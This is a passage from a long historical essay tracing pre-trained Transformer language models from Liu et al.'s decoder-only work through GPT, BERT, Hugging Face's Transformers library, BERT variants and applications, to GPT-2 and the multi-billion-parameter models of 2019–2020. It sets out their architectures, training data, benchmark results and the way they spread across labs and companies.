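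Liu and colleagues joined the source material and the finished article into one long sequence, separated by a marker, and trained a decoder to predict each token from the ones before it. To write a new article, the trained network continued from the source and the marker. Dropping the encoder removed almost half the parameters and gave the network more to learn from, because it had to predict the source text as well as the article. The team suspected that an encoder and a decoder working in the same language had to learn that language separately.

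The decoder could handle 4,000 tokens before the GPU ran out of memory. Its average error per token was 2.22, against 2.47 for the full Transformer, though its articles overlapped slightly less with the real ones (33.6 against 34.2 on ROUGE-L, which scores the words two texts share in the same order). Another version, which saved memory by comparing each token with fewer others, handled 11,000 tokens and scored 36.2 on ROUGE-L. An LSTM with attention scored 12.7, but it was very small, so the gap exaggerates the Transformer's advantage.

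Liu and colleagues' network was a language model in form, but they trained it for a single task and did not reuse it for other tasks.

### Pre-training before the Transformer

Pre-training predates the Transformer. In the early 2010s researchers used unlabelled text mainly to learn one vector for each word. These vectors helped, but "bank" had the same vector in "bank account" and "bank of the river".

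Dai and Le (2015), both at Google, pre-trained a whole network in *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning*. Le had co-written the 2014 translation paper with Sutskever. Dai and Le trained an LSTM on unlabelled text, either to reproduce a passage it had read or to predict each next word. They then used the resulting parameters as the starting point for a network that classified texts.

A year later Le, Peter Liu and another colleague extended this to translation in *Unsupervised Pretraining for Sequence to Sequence Learning* (2016). They observed that a decoder without its encoder is essentially a language model, so it could be pre-trained on ordinary text in the language it will write. Liu later led the Wikipedia project.

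Two projects in early 2018 made the approach much better known, and both used LSTMs. *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification* (Howard and Ruder, 2018) presented ULMFiT. Howard was at fast.ai, which teaches machine learning, and Ruder was at a university research centre in Galway. *A Comprehensive Survey on Word Representation Models* (2020) describes the method in three steps: train a language model on general text, continue training it on text from the target field, and then train it to classify. Fine-tuning can erase what a network learned earlier, so Howard and Ruder changed some layers more slowly than others and brought the layers into training gradually. Using the same three-layer LSTM for every task, they beat specialised systems on six standard classification tasks.

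The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, and the University of Washington introduced ELMo in February 2018. It used two LSTM language models, one trained to read from left to right and the other from right to left. ELMo joined the two models' internal vectors for each word, and researchers could feed the result into their existing systems in place of the old fixed vectors. Lecture slides from UT Austin describe huge gains on question answering and several other tasks.

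The same group had published a forerunner in 2017, but it had little effect. According to lecture slides from Georgia Tech, the researchers had tested it only on labelling words, where it improved results by 1% or less. Pre-training started slowly, according to the slides, because it needed a lot of data, the right architecture and careful tuning.

### GPT

OpenAI published GPT, short for generative pre-training, in June 2018. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan, Sutskever and a fourth author said they were motivated by the scarcity of labelled data. They considered the work of Dai and Le and of Howard and Ruder closest to their own, but thought it was limited by its use of LSTMs, which restricted prediction to a short range. They used Google's Transformer instead, in the decoder-only form, for which they cited Liu and colleagues.

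GPT had twelve decoder layers, each with twelve attention heads, and used vectors of 768 numbers. It could process 512 tokens at once, and its position vectors were learned rather than computed from sine waves. It had about 117 million parameters, a little over half as many as Google's big translation model of 2017, so it was not yet an attempt to build an unusually large model.

OpenAI trained GPT on BooksCorpus, a collection of more than 7,000 unpublished books that university researchers had assembled in 2015. Many were fantasy, adventure or romance. The collection held about 800 million words, and GPT was trained on all of it 100 times. Radford and colleagues wanted long continuous passages so that the network could learn to use distant context. The text used to train ELMo was about as large, but its sentences had been shuffled.

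To fine-tune GPT, they added one small output layer and kept training the entire network. They rewrote each task as a single sequence of tokens, so the network itself did not have to change. To judge whether one sentence follows from another, the program joined the two with a separator. For a multiple-choice question, it ran the network once for each answer and compared the scores. During fine-tuning the network also went on predicting next words, and the program minimised a combined error:

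total error = task error + 0.5 × next-word error

This addition seems to have mattered little. It helped on the larger datasets, but the average score across eight tasks was 74.7 with it and 75.0 without it.

GPT set new records on 9 of the 12 datasets it was tested on. It chose the right ending for a short story 86.5% of the time, where the previous best was 77.6%. On GLUE, a collection of nine language-understanding tasks, it scored 72.8, and the previous best was 68.9. It did worse than an earlier LSTM on one of the smallest datasets, which had about 2,500 training examples.

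Two further experiments tested the effects of pre-training and the Transformer separately. The same Transformer averaged 59.9 without pre-training, compared with 74.7 with it. A pre-trained LSTM averaged 69.1. Pre-training therefore contributed about fifteen points and the Transformer between five and six. The second comparison is loose, since the LSTM had one layer and the Transformer had twelve.

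Radford and colleagues also tried GPT on some tasks with no fine-tuning. To classify a film review, they added the word "very" to the end and checked whether the network gave a higher probability to "positive" or "negative". Performance on such tests rose steadily during pre-training. They took this as a sign that a language model learns to do many tasks because doing them helps it predict text. OpenAI pursued the idea with GPT-2 the next year.

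### BERT

In *BERT* (2018), Devlin, Chang and two colleagues at Google AI Language addressed a limitation of GPT. GPT draws only on earlier words, which is necessary for writing text but a handicap in understanding it. In "I accessed the bank account", GPT forms its vector for "bank" from "I accessed the", without using "account". BERT instead uses the Transformer's encoder, in which every position draws on the words on both sides.

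An encoder cannot learn by predicting each word in the ordinary way, because information about the word can reach its position through the other words. Suppose the network has to predict "store" in "the man went to the store to buy a gallon of milk", and the position for "store" may not draw on its own word directly. In the first layer, the vector for "gallon" can still take in information from "store", and in the second layer the position for "store" can get that information back from "gallon". The network could then score almost perfectly without learning any language.

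BERT's solution is to hide some words from the whole network. The program picks 15% of the tokens at random, about two in this twelve-word sentence, and replaces each with a blank marker. In Devlin's lecture slides, *Contextual Word Representations with BERT and Other Pre-trained Language Models*, the hidden words are "store" and "gallon", so the network has to fill both blanks in "the man went to the … to buy a … of milk". The words after the first blank make "store" much easier to guess than "the man went to the" would alone. If the network gives "store" a probability of 0.4 and "gallon" 0.2 (invented numbers), the errors are 0.92 and 1.61, averaging 1.26. Devlin explained the 15% as a compromise, because hiding fewer words makes training take too much computation, since the network learns only from the hidden ones, and hiding more leaves too little context.

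Blanks never occur in real tasks, so the program uses the marker for only 80% of the chosen words. It replaces another 10% with random words, as in "the man went to the running", and leaves the last 10% unchanged. The network must predict the original word in every case. Because any ordinary word might be a substitute, the network has to produce a useful vector for every word. The exact mixture made little difference after fine-tuning.

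The second exercise, next-sentence prediction, was meant to help with tasks that compare two texts. The program gives the network two passages. Half the time the second passage really follows the first, and half the time it is picked at random from elsewhere. If the first passage is about a man going to buy milk and the second is about penguins, the second is probably random. If the network gives the right answer a probability of 0.9, the error is 0.11. The program adds this to the error on the blanks, for a total of 1.37 in the example, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the sum. By the end of training, BERT was right 97% to 98% of the time. When BERT was trained without this exercise, its accuracy on one GLUE task, matching questions to sentences that answer them, fell from 88.4% to 84.9%, but on most others it fell by less than one point.

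Google trained BERT in two sizes. BERT Base had 12 layers, vectors of 768 numbers and 110 million parameters. BERT Large had 24 layers, vectors of 1,024 numbers and 340 million parameters. Both learned from 3.3 billion words of text from BooksCorpus and the English Wikipedia. Pre-training each model took four days, on 16 of Google's AI chips (TPUs) for Base and 64 for Large. As with GPT, fine-tuning added one output layer and adjusted all the parameters. It took at most an hour on a single Cloud TPU, a unit of four chips.

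Devlin and colleagues compared the models on eight of the nine GLUE tasks, leaving out one with a faulty dataset:

| Model | Maker | Network | Context for each word | Pre-training text | GLUE average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, inside an LSTM system | Allen Institute, University of Washington | LSTM | left and right, in separate networks | about 0.8 billion words | 71.0 |
| GPT | OpenAI | Transformer decoder | left only | 0.8 billion words | 75.1 |
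| BERT Base | Google | Transformer encoder | both sides together | 3.3 billion words | 79.6 |
| BERT Large | Google | Transformer encoder | both sides together | 3.3 billion words | 82.1 |

BERT Large beat GPT on all eight. On the smallest dataset, where GPT had fallen behind an LSTM, it scored 70.1 against GPT's 56.0.

SQuAD is a set of about 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. For each question, a system must mark the words in the paragraph that answer it. BERT's output layer scored each word as a possible start and a possible end of the answer, and the program chose the best pair. Several BERT models combined scored 93.2 on F1, which measures overlap with the answers people marked. The best earlier system had scored 91.7 and human readers 91.2. In a harder version, where some questions had no answer in the paragraph, BERT raised the record from 78.0 to 83.1, still below the human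 score of 89.5.

Google released BERT's code and trained parameters within weeks, and other organisations quickly adopted them. Shazeer later told The Batch that reusing one expensively trained Transformer for many tasks "really kicked off with BERT".

### What BERT took from GPT and ELMo

According to the BERT paper's appendix, the team deliberately made many design decisions to keep BERT as close to GPT as possible, so that a comparison would isolate the differences. They gave BERT Base the same number of layers and heads as GPT and vectors of the same length. GPT had about 7 million more parameters, almost entirely because its vocabulary had about 10,000 more tokens, each with its own vector of 768 numbers. BERT also used the same books, the same number of training steps and, "following OpenAI GPT", the same function inside the feed-forward network.

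BERT still had four times as much training text as GPT and processed four times as many words at each step. To check whether these advantages explained the result, Devlin and colleagues used the larger dataset to train a version of BERT Base that, like GPT, drew only on earlier words. It scored 77.8 on SQuAD, compared with 87.9 for a version that filled in blanks. Neither version used next-sentence prediction. The gap was much smaller in a test of whether one sentence follows from another, with scores of 82.1 and 83.9.

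BERT took from ELMo the aim of using context on both sides of a word, and Kenton Lee co-wrote both papers. BERT dropped ELMo's LSTMs and its practice of leaving the pre-trained network fixed and feeding its vectors to another system. When Devlin and colleagues tested BERT with its network fixed in this way, on finding names in text, it scored within 0.3 points of full fine-tuning.

Filling in blanks is older than both models. Psychologists and teachers know the exercise as the cloze test, which Wilson Taylor described in 1953 as a way to measure how readable a text is. In 2016, other researchers trained LSTMs to predict a word from the words on both sides of it.

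The masking that BERT introduced may have mattered less than BERT's results suggested. In *On “Scientific Debt” in NLP*, Nityasya, Wibowo and colleagues (2023) retrained ELMo, GPT and BERT with the same 110-million-parameter Transformer design, the same text and the same fine-tuning of the whole network. BERT scored 78.0 on GLUE and the new ELMo 76.8, whereas the original models had been more than eight points apart. The new ELMo used two networks reading in opposite directions, so it had twice as many parameters as BERT. Even so, most of the original gap evidently came from the Transformer, whole-network fine-tuning and extra data, and GPT had combined the first two before BERT. The retrained GPT trailed BERT by more than ELMo did, which supports the BERT team's view that context on both sides helps with these tasks.

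### Did GPT prompt BERT?

The timing fits the view that GPT prompted BERT. The papers appeared four months apart, and a pre-training run took four days, so a team that began in June could have finished by October. The BERT paper also presents its method largely as a remedy for GPT's one-directional processing of text.

Because BERT Base matches GPT in size, the team must have settled its published version after GPT appeared. But the training runs were short enough that they could have done so late in a project that was already under way when GPT appeared.

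The other reading is that both teams applied an idea already in circulation. Everything OpenAI combined was public, and most of it came from Google, including the Transformer, the decoder-only version and the 2015 pre-training method. Google researchers were also training Transformer language models themselves. The BERT paper mentions one from 2018 by Rami Al-Rfou and others, including the Transformer co-author Llion Jones. It had 64 layers and 235 million parameters, twice as many as GPT, though it predicted text letter by letter.

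The BERT team's own account leaves open whether GPT prompted the project. In *Open Sourcing BERT*, Devlin and Chang (2018) listed four works that BERT built on: the Dai and Le paper, GPT, ELMo and ULMFiT. They credited the Transformer as the foundation and called Cloud TPUs the missing piece, because the chips let them test and correct models quickly. They did not say when the project began or what prompted it. Devlin's lecture slides present a progression from Google's 2015 work through ELMo and GPT to BERT, which makes GPT the last step before BERT but not necessarily its cause.

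GPT clearly shaped BERT's form, and OpenAI showed before Google did that a pre-trained Transformer worked across many tasks. It is much less clear that Google needed the demonstration. ELMo and ULMFiT had drawn attention to pre-training by the spring of 2018, and replacing their LSTMs with a Transformer was an obvious next experiment for Google, which had invented the Transformer and employed a co-author of ELMo. Without GPT, Google might have published something like BERT some months later, or possibly on the same date with a different model as its main rival.

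## How BERT spread through universities, companies and open software, 2018 to 2021

### What Google released

Google released BERT's code at the start of November 2018, about three weeks after the paper. According to the notes that accompany the code (*Smaller BERT Models*, 2020), the release included trained copies of BERT Base and BERT Large, and scripts that repeated the paper's main experiments. Google put all of this under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use and change it, including in commercial products. By 23 November, Google had added a Chinese model and one that covered 104 languages.

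The trained parameters saved other people the most money, because pre-training took more than 99.9% of the chip time that BERT Large needed, and anyone who downloaded the parameters only had to do the fine-tuning. Devlin and Chang expected that most language researchers would never need to pre-train a model themselves.

The remaining work fitted on one graphics card, at least for the smaller model. Training usually stores four numbers for each parameter: the parameter itself, the latest correction to it, and two running averages that steady the corrections. At four bytes a number, the 110 million parameters of BERT Base take up about 1.8 gigabytes. That leaves plenty of room on a 12-gigabyte card for the intermediate results kept for each text. BERT Large needs about 5.4 gigabytes before processing any text, and its intermediate results are more than twice as big. Google warned that a 12-gigabyte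 card did not seem able to train BERT Large to answer SQuAD questions, even one example at a time.

A student with a good gaming graphics card could get close to the best results. BERT Base scored about 88.4 on SQuAD when fine-tuned on a 12-gigabyte card, and BERT Large scored about 91 on a Cloud TPU with 64 gigabytes. Smaller tasks took minutes. One, deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing, had only 3,600 examples, and Google told users to expect accuracy to vary between 84% and 88% across identical training runs.

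In March 2020 Google released 24 smaller BERT models, which it said were for institutions with less computing power. The smallest had two layers and scored 64.2 on GLUE. One with eight layers scored 73.5, slightly more than the twelve-layer GPT scored in 2018. Microsoft published the recipe its Bing search team used to pre-train BERT Large, so that customers could train their own versions.

### Hugging Face

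Google had written BERT in TensorFlow, its own software for building neural networks, but many researchers preferred PyTorch, which came from Facebook. Hugging Face, a start-up then making an "AI best friend" chatbot for teenagers, converted BERT to PyTorch. According to Contrary Research, the team published its version within a week of BERT's release. Google mentioned this version in its notes on 5 November and confirmed that it reproduced Google's results, though Google had no part in making it. Julien Chaumond, one of Hugging Face's founders, has said that the episode made the company's direction clear. In 2019 Hugging Face dropped the chatbot to build open-source tools.

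The conversion grew into a library called Transformers. Wolf, Debut and colleagues (2019) describe it in *Transformers* as three interchangeable parts. A tokenizer cuts text into tokens, a Transformer turns the tokens into vectors, and a small output layer, the head, turns the vectors into an answer. To move from sorting film reviews to finding names in news reports, a programmer keeps the first two parts and changes the head. To try RoBERTa instead of BERT, the programmer changes the model's name. The library worked with both PyTorch and TensorFlow.

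Hugging Face also ran a website, the Model Hub, where anyone could upload a trained model for others to load with two lines of code. By mid-2020 users had uploaded 2,097 models, and more than 400 people outside the company had contributed to the library. Wolf and colleagues report that the Allen Institute for AI distributed a model for scientific text through the Hub and promoted it in a challenge to extract information from papers about COVID-19. Researchers at New York University used the library to compare many pre-trained models on the same tasks. Plotly, a company that makes data dashboards, deployed a ready-made model to summarise documents, without doing any training itself.

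Wolf and colleagues name Google's Tensor2Tensor and original BERT code as the inspiration for the library's structure. They also list the fifteen families of Transformer it offered in 2020, which gives a rough picture of who was producing reusable models. Google had a hand in seven and Facebook in four. OpenAI made one, the entry for GPT and GPT-2, and DeepMind made none. Each family counts equally in the list, but GPT-2 was among the most downloaded models, so OpenAI's part in the spread was larger than one fifteenth, though still much smaller than Google's.

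The library kept growing after BERT was no longer new. Hugging Face's *Transformers v5* (2025) reports that, since November 2020, daily installations had risen from 20,000 to more than 3 million, model designs from 40 to more than 400, and compatible models on the Hub from roughly 1,000 to more than 750,000. The figure of 1,000 must be based on a narrower definition than the count of 2,097 from a few months earlier.

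### The variants

Once the code was public, other groups began to alter BERT. Most of the well-known variants appeared within eighteen months.

| Model | Makers | Paper | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioBERT | Korea University and Naver | January 2019 | Further pre-training on biomedical papers |
| SciBERT | Allen Institute for AI | March 2019 | Pre-training on scientific papers, with a vocabulary to match |
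| ERNIE | Baidu | April 2019 | Hides whole names and phrases |
| XLNet | Carnegie Mellon University and Google | June 2019 | Predicts words in random orders, without blanks |
| RoBERTa | Facebook and the University of Washington | July 2019 | Same network, more text and longer training |
| ELECTRA | Stanford University and Google | March 2020 | Detects replaced words |

BioBERT and SciBERT differed from BERT mainly in their training text. General text contains few sentences about subjects such as protein interactions, so the researchers trained these models on millions of scientific papers, using the same method. BioBERT's team could do this on a university budget because it started from Google's parameters and only had to continue the training.

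Baidu's ERNIE hid whole names and phrases during training, so the network had to work them out from the rest of the sentence. BERT hides individual tokens, and a rare name usually consists of several. Google's notes give the example of "Philammon", which BERT splits into "phil", "am" and "mon". If training hides only one piece, the network can almost tell what it is from the others, and learns little. Baidu worked first on Chinese, where Google's model treated each character as a token. In May 2019 Google made a smaller change of the same sort, hiding all the pieces of a word together, and a single BERT Large model's score on SQuAD rose from 91.0 to 92.8.

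XLNet addressed another weakness of the blanks. BERT guesses each hidden word separately, so if both "New" and "York" are hidden, it cannot use its guess at one to help with the other. XLNet instead predicts the words of a text in a random order, using the words earlier in that order, wherever they stand in the text. If the order for "she flew to New York" is "York", "she", "New", "flew", "to", XLNet predicts "New" from "York" and "she". Over many random orders, it learns to use context on both sides without ever seeing an artificial blank. XLNet beat BERT on twenty tasks.

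RoBERTa then cast doubt on how much of that gain came from the new method. The Facebook team kept BERT's network and its fill-in-the-blank task, dropped next-sentence prediction, used about ten times as much text and trained for longer. RoBERTa scored 88.5 on GLUE, against 88.4 for XLNet and 80.5 for the original BERT. Google had stopped training BERT too early. A good part of the progress of 2019 therefore came from training an existing design for longer on more text, which any company with enough chips could do.

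ELECTRA instead tried to get more out of each training step. A small network replaces some words in a text with plausible alternatives, turning "the chef cooked the meal" into "the chef ate the meal", and the main network predicts whether each word is the original. ELECTRA therefore learns from every token, whereas BERT learns only from the 15% it hides. A small version trained for four days on one GPU beat GPT, which had about eight times as many parameters. The largest version roughly matched RoBERTa with less than a quarter of the computation.

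### Benchmarks and university research

New York University, the University of Washington and DeepMind built the GLUE benchmark in 2018 and meant it to be hard. People who had read short instructions and a few examples averaged 87.1 on it. BERT scored 80.5 in October 2018, and XLNet exceeded the human average with 88.4 in June 2019. Baidu's ERNIE became the first system to score above 90 in December 2019. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019) reported that BERT-based models dominated the GLUE and SQuAD rankings.

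The universities, joined by Facebook and again by DeepMind, had announced a harder successor, SuperGLUE, in May 2019. It kept the two GLUE tasks with the most room for improvement and added others, such as answering questions that require reading several sentences together. A fine-tuned BERT scored around 70, and people scored 89.8. Systems from Microsoft and Google passed the human score in January 2021, about twenty months after the announcement. On the broad count of safety-motivated laboratories, DeepMind's help in making the tests that drove this competition is the only contribution from such a laboratory to this part of the history.

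Researchers who studied BERT found that high scores did not require much understanding. *A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020) surveyed more than 150 studies of BERT. Some showed that it had learned much grammar, such as matching verbs to their subjects even in meaningless sentences. Others found that its predictions did not change when researchers shuffled the words or removed the subject. Its predictions reflected the facts that people can walk into houses and that houses are big, but it could not infer that houses are bigger than people. It tended to predict that a person with an Italian-sounding name was Italian, even when this was wrong. Much of the network also seemed redundant. In one study, fewer than half of the attention heads showed a pattern that could have encoded something about language, and "Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT" reported that disabling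 some heads raised scores by up to 3.2 points.

The number of such studies is a measure of how far BERT had spread. Rogers and colleagues at the University of Copenhagen and the University of Massachusetts Lowell called it a "must-have baseline", meaning that researchers had to compare any new method against it. They also noted that its size limited how much researchers could experiment with pre-training. Most universities could study Google's finished model but could not afford to train many of their own.

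Citation counts are a cruder measure of this spread. By the end of 2025, Google Scholar had counted more than 170,000 citations of the Transformer paper and more than 100,000 of the BERT paper. Both totals include citations in preprints and passing mentions. On GitHub, where programmers share code, Ecosyste.ms recorded that 39,081 users had bookmarked Google's BERT code by 1 May 2025 and that people had made 9,674 copies to modify.

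### BERT in Google Search

In January 2019, Rodrigo Nogueira and Kyunghyun Cho of New York University applied BERT to search. They gave it a query and a passage as its two input texts and had it score how well the two matched. Their system beat the best earlier one on a large public test by 27%. Cho had also co-invented attention.

Google announced on 25 October 2019 that it was using BERT in its search engine (Abril, 2019, *Google Says Its Latest Tech Tweak Provides Better Search Results. Here's How*). Google estimated in *Understanding searches better than ever before* that BERT would help with one in ten English-language searches in the United States. It also applied BERT to the short answers at the top of the results page in two dozen countries. Some of the models needed so much computing power that Google used its Cloud TPUs to serve search results for the first time.

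Google's published examples show BERT interpreting small words that the old system had neglected. For the query "2019 brazil traveler to usa need a visa", the old system had returned pages for Americans going to Brazil because it gave too little importance to "to". For a query about parking on a hill with no curb, it had ignored "no". Because Google chose these examples, they show the kind of improvement it wanted but not how often BERT achieved it. Google also admitted that BERT's best guess for the state south of Nebraska was a community called South Nebraska. A year later, Google was using BERT for almost every query in English.

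Search gave Google a commercial reason, unrelated to artificial general intelligence, to develop Transformers. It also favoured small, fast models, because Google had to run them billions of times a day, so the company had little reason to train one a thousand times larger.

### Images, speech and proteins

Attention can process data other than text. It needs only a list of vectors and some signal of each one's position, so researchers in other fields had to find a way to turn their data into such a list.

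In October 2020, a Google team that included Jakob Uszkoreit, one of the Transformer's inventors, found a very simple way to apply the Transformer to images. Their Vision Transformer cuts an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 squares of 16 by 16, turns each square into a vector, adds a signal for its position, and passes the list to an encoder much like BERT's. Trained on the standard collection of 1.3 million labelled photographs, it did worse than comparable convolutional networks, which have a built-in assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together. Trained first on 300 million images from a private Google collection, it matched or beat the best convolutional networks and took less computation. Two months later, Facebook showed that better training methods could remove most of the need for private data. Its version learned from the standard collection alone, on a single computer,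 in less than three days.

In January 2021, OpenAI released CLIP, an image network and a text network trained together on 400 million captioned pictures so that a picture and its caption received similar vectors. The strongest versions used Google's Vision Transformer for the images. OpenAI published trained copies, and CLIP later became the most downloaded vision model on Hugging Face.

By 2018, researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences had used a Transformer to transcribe speech. Facebook's wav2vec 2.0 adapted BERT's pre-training to audio in June 2020. It hid stretches of unlabelled recordings and trained a network to pick the true content of each gap from among decoys. After pre-training on 53,000 hours of audio, the network needed only ten minutes of transcribed speech to reach a word error rate of 4.8% on clean recordings. This made speech recognition practical for languages with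 few transcripts.

The most celebrated use outside language was DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of amino acids in its chain. It first collects related proteins from other species and aligns them in a table, one per row. Positions in the chain that tend to change together across species probably touch in the folded protein. The network runs attention along the table's rows and columns, and continually uses this table to update a second one with an entry for every pair of positions. A final stage turns the result into coordinates. During training, the network also had to fill in hidden entries of the first table, an exercise taken from BERT. In a blind international contest in 2020, AlphaFold 2's median backbone error was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best method.

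AlphaFold 2 is the clearest case in this period where the narrow and broad counts differ. On the narrow count, DeepMind was an ordinary research laboratory taking the Transformer into biology, while on the broad count a safety-motivated laboratory had produced the most important scientific application of the Transformer up to that time. Others were doing related work, and Facebook had been training BERT-like models on protein sequences since 2019, but none had come close to AlphaFold's accuracy.

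### BERT-type models in 2025 and 2026

Public attention moved to chatbots after 2022, but people still download encoders far more often than the models behind chatbots. A community article that Hugging Face (2025) published in October examined the 50 most-downloaded model makers, who account for 80% of all downloads from the site. Text encoders made up more than 45% of these makers' downloads, and decoders made up 9.5%. BERT accounted for 64% of Google's downloads. RoBERTa accounted for 48.3% of Meta's, and Llama, Meta's family of large language models, for 9%.

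Much of the use is routine. Companies and researchers fine-tune encoders to judge whether a comment is favourable, pick out the names of people and firms, or process clinical notes. University groups in Japan and France maintain versions for their own languages, and a joint laboratory of a university and a company maintains a Chinese one. The most downloaded account on Hugging Face belongs to a group in Darmstadt whose models turn a whole sentence into one vector, so that a program can find passages with a similar meaning. One small model of this kind, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, had 255.4 million downloads as of 9 July 2026 (Friedman, *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*). The standard English BERT Base had 58 million in September 2026 (morinaga, 2026, *BERT-base-uncased, Electra, and why fill-mask models lead production NLP downloads*). These are probably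 monthly figures, because Hugging Face normally displays downloads for the past thirty days.

Download counts exaggerate the importance of small models. Friedman points out that the site counts automated systems and repeat users, so a program that fetches BERT every time it restarts adds one download each time. Most people use the largest models through paid services, which these figures omit. Still, the figures show that a very large amount of ordinary software depends on encoders.

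OpenAI ranks fifth among the makers, mainly because of CLIP and Whisper, its speech recogniser. Companies' models account for 63.2% of the downloads and universities' models for 20.7%. At the end of 2022, before Chinese models became popular, Google, Meta and OpenAI had up to 60% of downloads, according to The Decoder. This is good evidence that the Transformer would have reached most laboratories and businesses without OpenAI. It is weaker evidence about chatbots, which use decoders hundreds or thousands of times the size of BERT. A group that can fine-tune an encoder on one graphics card may not have the money or the wish to train such a large decoder.

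Few companies put money into new encoders after 2021, and many users kept running BERT, a model from 2018. ModernBERT, released in December 2024, was meant to replace it. Its makers included the French company LightOn and Answer.AI, a small research company co-founded by Jeremy Howard, who had worked on ULMFiT. They rebuilt the encoder with improvements that other developers had since made to decoders, and trained it on 2 trillion tokens. It can process 8,192 tokens at once, compared with BERT's 512, so it can take in a long contract or code file without splitting it.

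## Four companies build larger Transformers, 2019 to early 2020

Most people who used BERT ran a model that fitted on one graphics card. Between February 2019 and February 2020, four companies announced four Transformer language models too large for one card, each bigger than the one before.

| Announced | Model | Organisation | Design | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
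| February 2019 | GPT-2 | OpenAI | decoder | 1.5 billion | 10<sup>20</sup> to 10<sup>21</sup> |
| August 2019 | Megatron-LM | Nvidia | decoder | 8.3 billion | about 8 × 10<sup>21</sup> |
| October 2019 | T5 | Google | encoder and decoder | 11 billion | about 4 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
| February 2020 | Turing-NLG | Microsoft | decoder | 17 billion | about 1.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> |

The announcements did not include exact compute figures, so the last column holds estimates. The one for GPT-2 comes from Nvidia's *MegatronLM* project page, which gives "hundreds of exaflops" for training BERT or GPT-2, where an exaflop is 10<sup>18</sup> operations. The others use a rule of thumb that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, with one multiplication and one addition to make the prediction and about four operations to work out the corrections. According to Microsoft's *Turing-NLG*,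 the model of that name trained for 300,000 steps, each on 512 texts of 1,024 tokens, or 157 billion tokens in total. Multiplying by 17 billion parameters and by six gives 1.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations. Microsoft copied Nvidia's training settings, so the same calculation works for Megatron-LM.

T5 had fewer parameters than Turing-NLG but took more compute to train, because Google trained it on about a trillion tokens. Google led in training compute in early 2020, although headlines focused on parameter counts.

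### What Google had built before GPT-2

Google had been training very large language models since 2016, when Rafal Jozefowicz and others at Google Brain built LSTMs with about a billion parameters. In early 2017 Noam Shazeer and colleagues published a mixture-of-experts layer, which contains many separate feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small network that picks a few of them for each token. If a layer has 1,000 experts with a million parameters each and uses four at a time, it holds a billion parameters but uses only about four million for each token. The largest network they built this way had 137 billion parameters, but that number is not comparable with those in the table, because the models there use all their parameters on every token.

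Shazeer's next tool, Mesh-TensorFlow, was meant for ordinary Transformers. A programmer names the dimensions of each grid of numbers in the network and chooses which ones to divide among the chips, and the software handles the communication between chips. In late 2018, Google used it to train Transformers with up to about 5 billion parameters. The largest was more than three times the size of GPT-2, which came a few months later. The team tested the models on two established benchmarks, translation and predicting news text.

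### GPT-2

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) presented GPT-2 as a "direct scale-up of GPT", with more than ten times the parameters and training data. GPT-2 had 48 decoder layers and could process 1,024 tokens at once, twice as many as GPT.

OpenAI had already tried GPT on a few tasks without fine-tuning, and it tested this approach on a larger scale with GPT-2. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) proposed that a large enough language model would pick up many tasks from ordinary text, because the text contains demonstrations of them. For example, a news article might quote a politician in French and then translate the quote into English, so a network that predicts the English words well has learned a little translation.

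The team wanted varied text of reasonable quality, so they collected the web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with a score of at least three. The resulting dataset, WebText, contained 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text. The team then tested GPT-2 on tasks without training it further. They got summaries by putting "TL;DR:" after an article and letting the network continue the text. They got translations by giving it a few sentences, each joined to its translation by an equals sign, followed by a new sentence and another equals sign.

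| Task | GPT-2 | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Guess the last word of a long passage (accuracy) | 63.2% | 59.2%, previous best |
| Decide what an ambiguous pronoun refers to (accuracy) | 70.7% | 63.7%, previous best; over 92%, people |
| Answer questions in a conversation about a text (F1) | 55 | 89, people |
| Summarise news articles (average ROUGE) | 21.4 | 21.0, three sentences picked at random |
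| Translate French to English (BLEU) | 11.5 | 33.5, best system trained without paired sentences |
| Answer factual questions from memory (accuracy) | 4.1% | 30% to 50%, systems that search documents |

GPT-2 set records on the tasks closest to plain word prediction and did badly on most others. Radford and colleagues called its performance far from usable in practice. Its translation score still surprised them, because they had filtered non-English pages out of the training data and only about 10 megabytes of French remained.

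Their best evidence came from comparing models of different sizes. They trained four, from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and accuracy on the last-word task rose with size, from 46% to 55%, 60% and 63%. The smallest model answered fewer than 1% of the factual questions. The largest was still improving when training stopped, so there was no sign that a further increase in size would fail to help.

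Radford and colleagues described their work as similar to Jozefowicz's and found that the trends in a 2017 Baidu study of model and dataset size seemed to continue past a billion parameters. They drew more inspiration from an observation in Google's 2018 Wikipedia project that a network trained to write articles had also learned to translate names between languages. They also thanked several Google employees, including Shazeer, for help with training infrastructure.

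In February 2019 OpenAI published only the smallest version of GPT-2, because it feared that people would use the model to produce fake news, spam and abuse on a large scale. It acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the work, but hoped to give the field time to discuss what to publish. MIT Technology Review reported that the February version was 8% of the full size and that the next, in May, was about a quarter. OpenAI released a half-size version in August and the full model in November.

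Some other developers copied this caution. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington held back the largest versions of their model Grover, and the start-up AI21 Labs released only a small version of its text generator. By the November release, OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse" of GPT-2, although researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could fine-tune it to write propaganda.

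The episode also gives a rough measure of OpenAI's technical lead. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a model of the same kind more than five times as large. So other groups needed six months or less once they knew the result was worth having. The replications are weak evidence of how long those groups would have taken to try it without OpenAI's example.

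### Megatron-LM: splitting a layer across processors

The usual way to train on many GPUs is to give each one a complete copy of the network and a different batch of text, then average the corrections they compute for the network's weights. This fails when a copy doesn't fit in one GPU's memory. *Megatron-LM* (2019) described a simple way to divide every layer among several GPUs.

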